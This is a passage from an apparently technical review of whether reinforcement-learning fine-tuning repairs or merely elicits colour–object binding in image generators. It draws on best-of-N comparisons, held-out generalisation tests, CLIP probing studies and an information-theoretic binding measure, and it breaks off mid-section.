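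| Prompts with a correct picture, according to people | Without a position | With a position |
|---|---|---|
| One base picture | 65.8% | 26.6% |
| Any of 3 base pictures | 76.2% | 36.7% |
| Any of 8 base pictures | 85.9% | 51.9% |
| One tuned picture | 75.9% | 92.4% |

The base model caught up with the tuned model within three tries, except when the prompt specified a position, as in "a crown right of a sunflower". A labeller who sometimes accepts a wrong picture had up to eight chances to do so for the base model but only one for the tuned model. This may slightly inflate the base model's results in the first column, but it cannot explain its large deficit in the second.

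### Prompts about colour alone

Most of the prompts without a position do not test attribute binding, because they ask for a number of objects, for objects of any colour, or for one coloured object. Only 81 of the 319 pair colours with two or three objects, and the published results of the eight-picture search do not separate these from the rest. Bhatnagar's other comparisons do separate them, and the table below also includes the prompts that combine two colours with a position.

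| Prompts | Number | Judges: one base picture | Judges: any of 16 base pictures | Judges: one tuned picture | People: picker's choice from 16 | People: one tuned picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three coloured objects | 60 | 15.1% | 66.1% | 46.0% | 71.7% | 78.3% |
| Two coloured objects | 21 | 37.9% | 77.1% | 75.3% | 90.5% | 90.5% |
| Two colours and a position | 60 | 14.2% | 51.6% | 73.4% | 48.3% | 85.0% |

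With three coloured objects, the base model needed about 5.5 pictures to match one tuned picture, according to the judges. When people checked the pictures, the tuned model led the picker's choice from 16 base-model pictures by only 6.7 points, and by 8.3 points in a repeat with newly drawn pictures. Both intervals include zero, so the tuned model's lead on these prompts could be chance. With two coloured objects, people found no difference in either check, but there were only 21 such prompts.

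When the prompt also specified a position, the tuned model did much better than the untuned one. Layout was probably the difficulty, because people saw an equally large gap, 37 points, on position prompts that mentioned no colours.

Some colour combinations were much harder for the base model than others. If every three-colour prompt had the average success rate of 15.1%, a set of 16 pictures would include a correct one for 93% of the prompts, but the judges found one for only 66.1%. After 32 pictures, a quarter of the prompts still had no correct picture. The base model may fail consistently on combinations such as brown broccoli, or the judges may consistently reject colours that people would accept. The judges were certainly stricter than people here, passing 28% of the pictures that the picker chose for these prompts, while people passed 72%.

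### Why the automatic judges disagreed

In the first human check, people and both judges scored the same 796 pictures. The tuned model beat the picker's choice from 16 base-model pictures by 5.5 points in the human scores and 10.8 points in the detector judge's scores, but trailed it by half a point in the VLM judge's scores.

The detector judge missed more of the base model's successes. It passed 89.7% of the tuned model's pictures that people called correct, but only 78.9% of the base model's. Most of the difference came from prompts with colours, where the figures were 81.8% and 60.7%. Bhatnagar ruled out larger objects as the explanation, because the tuned model's objects were smaller on average. Replacing the reward's colour classifier with one from another source reduced the difference but did not remove it. The tuned model may have learned to use colours that such classifiers recognise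 easily, although Bhatnagar did not test this. If so, part of its higher binding score comes from clearer colours rather than better pairing.

The VLM judge erred in the opposite direction, passing 34.7% of the wrong base pictures and 18.8% of the wrong tuned ones. Another VLM had already chosen each base picture from 16 candidates, so the wrong ones tended to contain errors that VLMs overlook. A larger VLM and one from a different family were lenient in the same way.

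### Prompts that only one model solved

With up to 128 pictures per model, both models solved 362 of the 398 prompts and neither solved 13. The tuned model alone solved 20, and the base model alone solved three. A person checked these 23 cases. Bhatnagar then gave the base model 1,024 tries at each of the 20 prompts, and it solved ten. Eight of the other ten combined a position with unusual colours, such as "a green laptop left of a pink pizza".

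The full list is more informative about binding than the totals. Of the 20 prompts, 13 specify a position, five ask for exact numbers of objects, and only two are about colour alone. Within 1,024 tries, the base model solved one of these two (a white globe and a pink watermelon) but not the other (a red microwave, a brown broccoli and an orange tennis racket). Of the three prompts that only the base model solved, two ask for three coloured objects. On colour alone, each model therefore solved two prompts that the other did not, so there is no sign that tuning extended the range of colour pairings the model could draw.

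An increase in the frequency of existing successes explains less of the gain on prompts that specify a position. Bhatnagar calculates that about 4.5 base pictures should have matched one tuned picture if training multiplied the odds of success by the same factor on every prompt, as the formula for ideal training implies. At the same sampling settings, it took 7.2. The extra gain was on prompts where the base model was weak, many of which specify a position.

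### When the base model overtakes

Wang and Ying found that the base model overtook the public Flow-GRPO model on GenEval 2 when both were given more tries. With one picture per prompt, the Flow-GRPO model scored 0.235 and the base model 0.180. The two were level at about 32 pictures, and at 128 the base model led 0.685 to 0.666.

To explain the reversal, they rank each model's pictures for a prompt from worst (u = 0) to best (u = 1). If ΔQ(u) is the tuned model's average lead in score at rank u, its lead with N tries is

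∫₀¹ ΔQ(u) · N uᴺ⁻¹ du

All ranks count equally when N = 1, but when N = 128, half of the weight falls on the best 0.5% of pictures, where the tuned model scored lower than the untuned one. The reversal was clearest on prompts with nine or ten elements, where tuning had barely helped even with a single picture.

Bhatnagar's tuned model, by contrast, stayed ahead at every number of tries when the best picture was chosen using the judges' verdicts, up to 32 pictures on all prompts and 128 on the hard ones. The prompts may account for the disagreement, since Bhatnagar's follow the sentence templates used in training and GenEval 2's do not. The scoring may matter too, because when the metric is also used to pick the best of 128 pictures, it can pick one whose mistakes it fails to detect. Wang and Ying checked this by using one VLM to pick and another to score, and the base model still overtook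 the tuned one. But the two VLMs may miss the same mistakes, as Bhatnagar's picker and VLM judge seem to have done.

Reinforcement learning can improve a model without making its best pictures worse. Wang and Ying also trained SD3.5-Medium with a version of Flow-GRPO that credits each picture for how much it raises the best score in groups of up to 16. This model beat the base model both with one picture (0.229) and with 128 (0.700).

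### The debate about language models

Similar reversals had already started a debate about language models. Yue and colleagues found that a base model could solve almost all the problems its tuned version could. In one training run, single-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved in 256 tries fell. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes training that makes a model's existing successes more reliable but causes it to lose access to other correct solutions.

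This trade-off may have a general explanation. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) models training as a choice among strategies and proves that if each strategy works only on its own problems, any update that raises average single-try success must lower success on some problem. The trade-off can disappear if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem. Reliably reading from the prompt which colour goes with which object might be such a strategy, in which case training could improve binding without lowering success on other prompts.

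Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 tuned models with their base models on physics and mathematics, using eight tries per problem. Problems that the base model failed on every try added at most 2.1 percentage points to the tuned model's score, after subtracting those that only the base model solved. Of 144 physics problems that only a tuned model had solved, 3.5% held up when Yang sampled more answers or read the solutions. Where the limit on answer length was tight, most of the change in scores came from whether models finished within it. This effect has no counterpart in an image generator, which always runs a fixed number of steps.

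*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues instead that training on problems in a suitable order can extend a model's reasoning beyond that of its base model, and Yang cites earlier work that reports the same for prolonged training. The language results make it plausible to start by assuming that fine-tuning image generators also elicits abilities they already have, but Bhatnagar's results on position prompts show that this may not hold for every skill.

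### Could the successes be luck?

A model without any ability to bind can easily produce a red cube and a blue ball by luck, whereas computer code that passes a long series of tests is very unlikely to be a lucky guess. The chance of a correct picture depends on how such a model would choose its colours. The table compares three possibilities, assuming that all the objects appear in the picture.

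| How such a model colours the objects | Objects | Correct in 1 try | Correct at least once in 3 | In 16 | In 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses each colour in the prompt once, in random order | 2 | 50% | 88% | >99.9% | >99.9% |
| | 3 | 17% | 42% | 95% | >99.9% |
| Gives each object any colour in the prompt | 2 | 25% | 58% | 99% | >99.9% |
| | 3 | 3.7% | 11% | 45% | 99% |
| Gives each object any of 11 colours | 2 | 0.8% | 2.5% | 12% | 65% |
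| | 3 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 9% |

A model that shuffled the three colours at random would produce a correct picture within 16 tries for 95% of the prompts. SD3.5-Medium produced one for 66.1%, by the judges' strict standard. Its successes with many tries are therefore no evidence that it can bind. Even the white globe and pink watermelon could be luck, because a model that picked each colour at random from 11 would almost certainly get both right within 1,024 tries.

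The success rate for single pictures is better evidence. SD3.5-Medium's score of 0.52 on GenEval's binding prompts is close to the earlier estimate for perfect pairing. Random pairing would halve that estimate to about 0.26. GenEval combines objects and colours at random, so the objects' usual colours could not have helped much. The untuned model must have been using the prompt's pairing most of the time.

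SDXL, by contrast, scored 0.23, below the 0.27 that the same calculation predicts for random pairing. Its occasional correct pictures could all be lucky, so we would learn little from best-of-N about whether SDXL can bind. Elicitation therefore explains gains on SD3.5-Medium much better than it would explain any gain in pairing on SDXL.

For three coloured objects, the evidence is less direct. The judges passed 15.1% of SD3.5-Medium's single pictures, slightly below the 17% that random shuffling could reach. But the judges were stricter than people on the picker's choices, passing only 28% where people passed 72%. If they were equally strict with single pictures, people would accept about 39% of them, more than twice the chance rate. This estimate is rough because the picker's choices were not typical pictures. Human labels for a random sample would settle the question.

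Best-of-N can also miss an ability that the model has, because a new seed changes the starting noise but not how the model processes the prompt. Park and colleagues' small diffusion models could draw small blue circles when their internal vectors were adjusted, before they could do so reliably from ordinary prompts. Park and colleagues suggest that larger generators also have such hidden abilities. SD3.5-Medium's failure to draw a green laptop left of a pink pizza in 1,024 tries may mean that it lacks the ability, or that the prompt does not bring it out.

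## Do the gains reach combinations that were not trained on?

A model that uses the prompt to decide which colour goes where should also handle combinations missing from its fine-tuning, while one that learned a shortcut may fail on them. A test prompt can be new in five ways, and success with one is weak evidence of success with the others. Suppose the training prompts were "a red cube and a blue ball" and "a blue ball and a green cone".

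| What is new | Example of a test prompt |
|---|---|
| The pairing of a known object with a known colour | "a green cube and a blue ball" |
| The object | "a red cube and a blue vase" |
| The number of bindings | "a red cube, a blue ball and a green cone" |
| The type of attribute | "a wooden cube and a metal ball" |
| The wording | "a cube and a ball, the first red and the second blue" |

"New" here means absent from fine-tuning. The base model may have seen plenty of green cubes in its original training.

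Flow-GRPO raised SD3.5-Medium's score on GenEval's binding prompts from 0.52 to 0.86, but the model had probably already trained on the pairs of objects and colours in those prompts. Liu and colleagues removed the test prompts from the training set, but not the pairs they contain. GenEval's scripts combine 80 objects with ten colours, which makes 800 pairs. Each binding prompt uses two pairs, so 2,000 random binding prompts in the training set would include about 99% of the 800. For example, the model had probably trained on brown giraffes and on white stop signs, but not in the same prompt.

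### New objects in a familiar template

In the harder test by Liu and colleagues, which used 60 object classes for training and 20 others for testing, fine-tuning raised the binding score from 0.47 to 0.77. Every pairing of a colour with a test object was therefore new, but the colours, the template and the number of objects were the same as in training.

Better drawing could explain nearly all of this gain. On the held-out classes, the two-object score rose from 0.73 to 0.94, and the score for one coloured object rose from 0.87 to 0.97. By the earlier rough estimate (two objects × colour²), these improvements would raise the binding score by 33 points, from 0.55 to 0.88, and it actually rose by 30. The model did learn something it could apply to unfamiliar objects, but this may have been how to draw both objects and colour them clearly.

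Wan, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *dFlowGRPO*, repeated the test on a different kind of generator, FUDOKI. It is a discrete flow model, which represents a picture as 576 tokens from a fixed vocabulary and revises them step by step. They also trained on 60 of GenEval's classes and tested on the other 20, where the binding score rose from 0.559 to 0.761.

The rough estimate doesn't work for FUDOKI. The untuned model scored 0.46 for drawing two of the held-out objects but 0.56 for drawing two in the right colours, although the second task includes the first. This may be because the two tasks use different prompts. The replication confirms that the gain extends to new objects, but it's still unclear whether FUDOKI got better at pairing colours with objects or at drawing the objects. Its two-object score rose by 32 points, more than its binding score did.

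Bhatnagar tested prompts with three coloured objects, one more than in GenEval's training template. Automatic judges passed three times as many of the tuned model's single pictures as the base model's. Liu and colleagues tested larger numbers of objects, but without attributes. After training on two to four objects, the model's counting score for five or six rose from 0.13 to 0.48. This is a large gain, but the test did not measure whether the model gives each object the right colour.

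### From colour to shape and texture

Both teams also tested their GenEval-trained models on T2I-CompBench++. Its colour prompts use new objects and somewhat different wording, and its shape and texture prompts test attribute types that GenEval never rewards.

| T2I-CompBench++ | SD3.5-Medium | After Flow-GRPO | FUDOKI | After dFlowGRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.799 | 0.838 | 0.464 | 0.553 |
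| Shape | 0.567 | 0.613 | 0.349 | 0.394 |
| Texture | 0.734 | 0.724 | 0.430 | 0.507 |

For SD3.5-Medium, the shape score rose slightly more than the colour score, so the gain was not confined to colour, the attribute that the reward checked. The texture score fell by one point. If fine-tuning had taught the model a general way of attaching adjectives to nouns, the texture score should have risen too, provided that swapped textures were keeping it down. But poorly rendered textures may have kept it down instead. The benchmark's VLM can give a leather chair a low score because its surface doesn't look like leather, even when the leather hasn't appeared on another object.

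The drop is also too small to show that tuning harmed texture binding, since it comes from one training run and 300 test prompts. FUDOKI's texture score rose by nearly eight points after the same kind of training, so texture scores can rise under a GenEval reward. But FUDOKI started far lower and may have gained just by drawing objects it used to leave out. To settle this, someone would have to count swapped textures separately from missing objects and unconvincing surfaces.

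Wan and colleagues suggest that their gains on this benchmark may instead reflect the similarity between some of its prompts, including those for colour, and the GenEval training prompts. They found no such gain on DPG-Bench, a set of 1,065 long prompts that each describe several objects in detail. FUDOKI's overall score there was 77.95 before tuning and 77.86 after, and its attribute score moved from 84.18 to 84.28. They suspect that the prompts' length and complexity explain this. DPG-Bench prompts have both new wording and more bindings per scene, so the result does not show which of the two prevented the gain from carrying over.

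### Training on prompts from elsewhere

If a model improves on GenEval after training on quite different prompts, then knowing GenEval's template cannot be the reason. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *PromptEcho*, used captions of 200 to 400 words, which a VLM had written for about 100,000 pictures. Their reward comes from the same VLM. It looks at the generated picture and, for each token of the caption, gives the probability that this token comes next:

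reward = (1/n) Σₜ log p(token t | earlier tokens, picture)

where n is the number of tokens. If the caption describes a red cube and the picture shows a blue one, "red" should become less probable and the reward should fall. Nobody has to write questions or label pictures.

*APT* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to choose the training prompts. In each round, a VLM checks the generator's pictures against short lists of requirements. The language model then reads the results and writes 480 new prompts, most of them aimed at what the generator does badly. None of the training prompts come from the benchmarks.

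The table gives GenEval binding scores for both methods. The estimates again come from each model's two-object and single-colour scores.

| Model | Training | Binding before | Binding after | Estimate before | Estimate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z-Image | PromptEcho | 0.59 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
| QwenImage-2512 | PromptEcho | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| SD3.5-Medium | APT | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
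| FLUX.1-dev | APT | 0.43 | 0.64 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| Lens | APT | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| LongCat-Image | APT | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.78 |
| Janus-Pro | APT | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.75 |

All seven models improved, so a binding gain does not require training on the benchmark's own sentences. Z-Image's binding score rose by 14 points, although its score for single coloured objects stayed at 0.86 and its two-object score rose only from 0.91 to 0.94. Better drawing would account for about two of those 14 points, so Z-Image probably got better at pairing colours with objects. FLUX.1-dev gained about seven points more than better drawing would account for. The other five models gained about as much as better drawing would predict, or less.

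These results test new wording but not new objects or pairings, because long captions of 100,000 pictures must include many of the everyday objects and colours in GenEval. APT raised SD3.5-Medium only to 0.66, whereas Flow-GRPO, which trained on GenEval's template with GenEval's scorer, raised it to 0.86. Some of Flow-GRPO's 20-point advantage could disappear with other prompts, but the two methods also differ in their training algorithms and in how much of the training concerned binding.

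Diagnosing a model's weaknesses with the benchmark's own prompts does not always improve binding. When Zhang and colleagues used GenEval's prompts for this instead of their own broader set, SD3.5-Medium's position score rose from 0.26 to 0.68, but its binding score fell from 0.56 to 0.36. The training prompts may have concentrated too heavily on position. The same change did not hurt binding in the generator Lens, so the fall could also be the result of one bad run.

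### When the reverse is more common

Some combinations are hard because the training pictures nearly always show the opposite. *Role Bias in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Malakouti and Kovashka, 2025) studied prompts such as "mouse chasing cat". These prompts test the binding of roles rather than attributes, but the error has the same form as a colour swap because the picture has the right animals and the right action, but the cat chases the mouse.

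Malakouti and Kovashka chose ten actions, each with a usual direction and a rare one, and used VQAScore to measure how well pictures matched the text. SDXL's pictures for the rare prompts averaged 56.6 for the prompt itself and 79.7 for its reverse. DALL-E 3, a much larger model, had the same bias. Yet the models could draw a mouse chasing a boy, which must also be rare in training data. Malakouti and Kovashka conclude that models struggle to draw a mouse chasing a cat mainly because they were trained on so many pictures of cats chasing mice, and less because they saw few pictures of the requested scene.

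The remedy, ReBind, uses ordinary supervised fine-tuning to train SDXL on images generated by DALL-E 3. The images show intermediate combinations that keep one of the two unusual roles. For "mouse chasing cat", they include a mouse chasing a boy and a dog chasing a cat, but never a mouse chasing a cat.

| Training of SDXL | Score for the rare prompt | Score for its reverse |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.6 | 79.7 |
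| Pictures made for the rare and the usual prompts | 70.1 | 85.1 |
| Intermediates, equal weights | 63.4 | 75.5 |
| Intermediates, up to five times the weight on the unusual actor | 57.9 | 65.8 |

In the last row, the gap between the two scores shrank from 23.1 points to 7.9, but the score for the requested scene barely changed. SDXL mostly stopped drawing the usual scene without getting much better at the rare one. Human judges still preferred the tuned model's pictures to SDXL's in 69% of comparisons, though they saw only the three highest-scoring pictures for each prompt. With equal weights, the score for the requested scene rose by about seven points and the bias shrank less.

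Malakouti and Kovashka say that training SDXL directly on the rare and usual prompts made it overfit to the usual scenes. The scores only partly support this, because that version scores highest for both the requested scene and its reverse. The training data were also faulty, because DALL-E 3, which made the pictures, has the same bias. Many of its pictures for "mouse chasing cat" showed a cat chasing a mouse. The comparison shows that mislabelled pictures can reinforce a common combination, but correct pictures of the rare scene might have worked well.

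They also trained a single model on six of the actions and tested how far the benefit spread.

| Test prompts | Rare prompt, before → after | Its reverse, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| New combinations of trained parts | 65.0 → 71.5 | 84.5 → 72.9 |
| New objects, trained action | 67.0 → 70.5 | 69.6 → 71.6 |
| New but similar action | 54.7 → 41.9 | 64.2 → 47.3 |
| New and unrelated action | 51.7 → 54.8 | 90.0 → 91.2 |

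The first row shows the clearest benefit. New objects had little bias to remove, and for unrelated actions, such as a baby feeding a woman, almost all of the bias remained. For similar actions both scores fell, so the smaller gap does not indicate better pictures. Each row is based on only two or three prompts.

The equivalent test for colours would be to train on purple cars and white carrots, then ask for a purple carrot. ReBind's first row makes this worth trying, but a role is much harder to draw than a colour, so the result for colours could be better or worse.

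### Does reinforcement learning overfit less?

In supervised tuning, the most common combinations in the training examples have the most influence, whereas in reinforcement learning a familiar but wrong answer receives no reward. Fu and Liu (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, compared the two methods on new combinations of known parts. They tested the language models Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, but no image generators.

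The models had to translate sentences into sequences of actions or formal queries. A model might train on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left", then be tested on "jump twice and turn left". When the supervised models got a new combination wrong, they often produced a structure that was common in training. Training them further with reinforcement learning made this less frequent and raised accuracy on every test, mostly by one to four percentage points. The largest gain was on commands longer than those in training, where Llama's accuracy rose from 11.9% to as much as 23.4%.

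A simple reward for exactly correct answers did about as well as one that also gave credit for the right parts and the right structure. Reinforcement learning beat supervised training mainly on the first answer. With many attempts, the supervised models did about as well, so they could often already produce the right combination but ranked a familiar one above it. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to have elicited an existing ability more than it repaired binding.

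It is uncertain whether the same holds for image generators. In the BiDPO experiments, supervised tuning did not improve SDXL's colour score and preference training did, but the experiments did not withhold any colour–object pairs. The language tasks also have one correct answer, whereas a prompt for a red cube and a blue ball has many correct pictures, and the base model is much more likely to draw some of them than others.

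### How the original training limits new combinations

With small synthetic datasets, researchers can control exactly which combinations a model sees. In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models on 5,000 pictures of single shapes. Each shape was a circle or a triangle, red or blue, and large or small, which makes eight combinations. In the basic setup, the training set included only the large red circle and the three shapes that differ from it in one property. The model received the properties as a three-digit code, so a text encoder could not cause errors by mixing them up.

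The other four combinations differ in how far they are from the training set. A large blue triangle is one step away, because changing its colour gives the large red triangle. A small blue triangle is two steps away. The models first memorised the training combinations, then learned to draw those one step away, and only later the one two steps away.

Okawa and colleagues score a picture by multiplying the probabilities that its shape, colour and size are right. If each probability is 0.5, the product is about 0.13. At 0.8 it is 0.51, and at 0.95 it is 0.86. The combined score stays low while the separate skills improve, then climbs quickly. They call this multiplicative emergence. The ability to combine attributes can seem to appear suddenly even when each skill improves gradually. Similarly, if fine-tuning modestly improved how a model draws and colours each object, it could produce a larger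 jump in a score that requires everything to be right.

When a property was rare in training, the models also needed considerably more steps before they could use it in new combinations. Okawa and colleagues tried to correct bad generalisation by fine-tuning and found this "generally insufficient" for learning new capabilities. That result favours elicitation over repair, though they warn against applying findings from such a small system directly to large generators. Their pictures also contain only one object, so they test whether a model can draw a blue triangle, which is a prerequisite for drawing a blue triangle and a red circle together.

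In later work from the same group, Park, Okawa and colleagues found that models could draw a combination missing from training if researchers adjusted them internally, before they could draw it from ordinary prompts. A model may therefore have the ability before it produces good pictures, which complicates the finding about steps.

One failure of Stable Diffusion 2.1 fits both this research and ReBind. When Okawa and colleagues asked it for pandas in unusual colours, it tended to tint the background or the lighting. They suggest that it had not seen pandas in different colours. By Malakouti and Kovashka's reasoning, the cause could equally be that it had seen so many black and white ones. The first explanation calls for training on more pandas in unusual colours, while the second may call only for more unusual colours on other animals.

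### The missing experiment

None of the fine-tuning experiments on large generators controls what the base model was originally trained on. When SD3.5-Medium succeeds on a held-out class after fine-tuning with Flow-GRPO, it may be using pictures of that object in that colour from its original training. A stronger test would withhold some colour–object pairs from both the original training and the fine-tuning.

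Researchers could select a tenth of GenEval's 800 object-colour pairs, spread out so that every object and every colour still appears in many of the remaining pairs. They would train one generator without the selected pairs and another with them, then fine-tune both on prompts that leave those pairs out. They would test single objects first, because if a generator cannot draw a purple carrot by itself, its failure on "a purple carrot and an orange cup" is not a binding error. People would then count the colour swaps on two-object prompts before and after fine-tuning.

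If binding improved as much on the withheld pairs as on the trained pairs, fine-tuning would probably have done more than teach the generator the trained pairs. The generator's performance before tuning would then help show whether tuning repaired binding or drew out an ability the generator already had.

Training on web data makes this difficult. Captions seldom name every colour, so a search for "purple carrot" would miss most of the pictures that need to be removed. A vision model would have to inspect the whole collection, and it would still miss some purple carrots in drawings, shop displays and backgrounds. The text encoder was trained on separate web data, which would need the same filtering. The researchers would then have to train two large generators from scratch.

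One compromise is to extend the artificial worlds to two objects and several colours, where withholding a pair is trivial. For real generators, an easier option is to withhold pairs only from fine-tuning, which would need just a small change to the scripts that produce GenEval-style training prompts. A smaller gain on the withheld pairs would be direct evidence that the gain is narrow, but if the gain did not shrink, both repair and elicitation would remain possible.

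## Is the binding information missing before fine-tuning?

Researchers can also check whether they can tell which object is red from the untuned model's vectors for "a red cube and a blue ball". This helps distinguish fine-tuning that adds missing binding information from fine-tuning that draws out information the model already had. Most of this work concerns CLIP and other encoders, not complete image generators.

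### How a vector can lose the pairing

Suppose a model has one vector for each word and represents a prompt by adding them up. Then

red + cube + blue + ball = blue + cube + red + ball

Addition ignores order, so both prompts get the same vector. This is called a bag-of-words code because it records which words occurred but not which belong together.

Multiplying each colour by its object restores the difference. Let ⊙ mean multiplying two vectors number by number. The first prompt gives red ⊙ cube + blue ⊙ ball, the second gives blue ⊙ cube + red ⊙ ball, and subtracting the second from the first leaves

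(red − blue) ⊙ (cube − ball)

This is zero only if, at every position, either the two colour vectors or the two object vectors have the same number. For example, let red be (2, 1), blue (1, 3), cube (1, 2) and ball (4, 1).

| | Red cube, blue ball | Blue cube, red ball |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of the four words | (8, 7) | (8, 7) |
| Sum of the two products | (6, 5) | (9, 7) |

A model could also store an unrelated vector for every combination, such as one for red cubes and another for blue cubes. That would separate the two prompts just as well, but the vector for a red cube would not help the model construct one for a purple cube. With the product, a model that has vectors for "purple" and "cube" can combine them even if it was never trained on a purple cube.

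### Reading the pairing from CLIP

CLIP matches pictures to captions as if it used a bag-of-words code. In *CLIP Behaves Like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-Modally but Not Uni-Modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) gave it pictures of two objects, each with a correct caption and one that swapped the colours. CLIP turns the picture and each caption into a single vector, then picks the caption whose vector is more similar to the picture's. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP was right 56% of the time on CLEVR (computer-rendered cubes, spheres and cylinders) and 50% of the time on PUG:SPARE (coloured animals in realistic settings).

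The researchers then examined the two encoders separately. For each kind of object, they trained a linear probe to predict its colour from the summary vector of either the picture or the caption. A linear probe can only compute a weighted sum of the vector's numbers for each possible answer. As a control, they trained new encoders to list the colours in a scene without assigning them to objects, and probed those encoders the same way.

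| Probe accuracy on CLEVR | Pictures | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Bag-of-words control | 0.66 | 0.85 |
| Guessing among eight colours | 0.12 | 0.12 |

The right baseline is about 0.56, not 0.12. That is the accuracy of a probe that could identify both colours in the scene but not which object had which, since it would be right half the time when the colours differed and always right when they matched. The control encoders scored higher than that, so they must have kept some of the pairing even though their training never required it. For captions, CLIP's lead over the control is only 15 points.

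A search task gives stronger evidence. The target was a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so it differed from the other objects only in its combination of features, as in Treisman and Gelade's experiments. A linear classifier using CLIP's picture vector detected the target with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. With an untrained copy of CLIP, the classifier did no better than chance. The colour probes also worked fairly well as scenes grew to ten objects, with scores staying above 0.8 for captions but falling to about 0.6 for pictures.

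Koishigarina and colleagues conclude that both encoders record the pairing but do so in different ways, so comparing their vectors directly misses it. To test this, they left CLIP unchanged and inserted a matrix A into the comparison:

similarity = picture vector · (A × caption vector)

The matrix A changes nothing at first. Training then adjusts it so that correct captions score higher than wrong ones, including those with swapped attributes. A has about 590,000 parameters, compared with 428 million in CLIP.

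| Choosing the right caption | CLIP | CLIP with the matrix | CLIP fully retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR, new scenes | 0.58 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| PUG:SPARE, new scenes | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Gains on photographs were smaller. On the attribute questions of ARO, a benchmark of correct and altered captions, the matrix raised accuracy from 0.63 to 0.69, and full retraining with swapped captions reached 0.71. Without swapped captions, the matrix reached only 0.64, although on CLEVR it did equally well with or without them.

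This looks like elicitation on a small scale. CLIP's choices were close to chance, yet a small change in how it compares vectors recovered pairings that its encoders had already recorded. Similarly, SDXL's no-better-than-random binding score does not prove that it lacks the information.

The test scenes were new only in which two objects appeared together. Koishigarina and colleagues withheld certain combinations from training, such as a red cube with a blue sphere, but kept red cubes with other partners, because a probe for the colour of cubes cannot learn to predict "red" without examples of red cubes. The matrix could therefore have learned how the two encoders represent each of the 24 coloured shapes, without learning a general rule for pairing colours with shapes.

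### Does CLIP have a rule for new pairs?

In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) estimated a vector for each object by averaging CLIP's vectors for all the scenes that contained it. The sum of two objects' vectors was close to CLIP's vector for a scene with both. These sums explained 90% of the variation among caption vectors and 78% among vectors for CLEVR pictures.

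Vector arithmetic could also edit a scene. Subtracting the vector for a red cube from a scene's vector and adding the one for a green cube gave a result close to CLIP's vector for the edited scene. On CLEVR, the closest real scene was the intended one almost every time if the two original objects differed in both colour and shape, but only 38% of the time if they shared a colour or a shape. For captions, the figures were 99% and 73%.

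A sum of object vectors can preserve which colour belongs to which object, but only if the vector for a red cube is more than "red" plus "cube", because a sum of word vectors loses the pairing. In CLIP, the difference is small. On PUG:SPARE, sums of separate colour and animal vectors explained 84% of the variation among caption vectors, and sums of whole-object vectors explained 92%. But binding depends on this small difference. A probe could still identify the objects in 99% of captions after the researchers subtracted the separate feature vectors, but in only 4% after they subtracted the whole-object vectors.

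Uselis and colleagues next trained a small network to predict CLIP's vector from a list of features, such as "red, cube, blue, sphere". The test scenes contained only objects that the network had not trained on, though it had seen their colours and shapes separately. Probes found the right features in up to 97% of the predicted picture vectors and all of the predicted caption vectors, but found the right objects in at most 17% of the picture vectors and 21% of the caption vectors. Two other prediction methods did worse. CLIP therefore seems to build its object vectors largely case by case, which may be why its two encoders do not match. Uselis and colleagues acknowledge that this test measures complexity only relative to the prediction methods they tried.

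Other encoders can learn a general rule. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of small transformers from scratch. In each pair, one encoded scenes of up to two objects and the other encoded questions about a single object or feature. The test scenes contained only objects withheld from training.

| Possible objects | Share needed in training for reliable binding |
|---|---|
| 400 | about 50% |
| 2,500 or more | about 30% |
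| 125,000 | between 30% and 40% |

With 125,000 objects, accuracy on the withheld ones jumped from below chance to nearly perfect over that narrow range. The models recognised separate features much earlier.

To find out what rule the successful models had learned, the researchers fitted three formulas to their scene vectors. For a red cube and a blue ball, the formulas are:

1. red + cube + blue + ball
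2. the same sum, plus red₁ ⊙ cube₁ + blue₂ ⊙ ball₂
3. the same sum, plus red₁ ⊙ cube₁ ⊙ blue₂ ⊙ ball₂

The small numbers mean that a word has one vector for the first object and another for the second. Without them, the product in the third formula would be the same for both pairings, because multiplication, like addition, gives the same result in any order. The purely additive formula predicted which features were present but not which objects were. Both formulas with products could also predict withheld objects, and the third did best. Across about 500 models, those that bound new objects well also tended to fit the third formula well. CLIP did not fit it. The formula recovered the features in CLIP's vectors but almost none of the objects.

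A good fit does not prove that a network carries out this multiplication. The experiment shows that binding can extend to pairs withheld from all of a model's training, though nobody has yet tested this in a large image generator. It also suggests that a model needs training on a wide range of combinations before it learns a general rule. Training on a few common combinations might only add more special cases.

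### Measuring binding in bits

Probe accuracy depends on the number of objects in a scene and the chance of guessing correctly, so scores from different experiments are hard to compare. *Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure based on information theory.

Let O be a list with a yes or no for every possible object (red cube, blue cube, red ball and so on), F a similar list for features, and Z the model's vector. The entropy H(O) is the uncertainty about O in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The binding information in Z is the amount by which knowing Z reduces that uncertainty:

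I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

Some of this reduction comes only from knowing which features are present. If a scene contains nothing blue, it cannot contain a blue cube. A list of objects determines the list of features, so I(O; Z) splits into information about features and information about how they combine. The second part is

I(O; Z | F) = I(O; Z) − I(F; Z)

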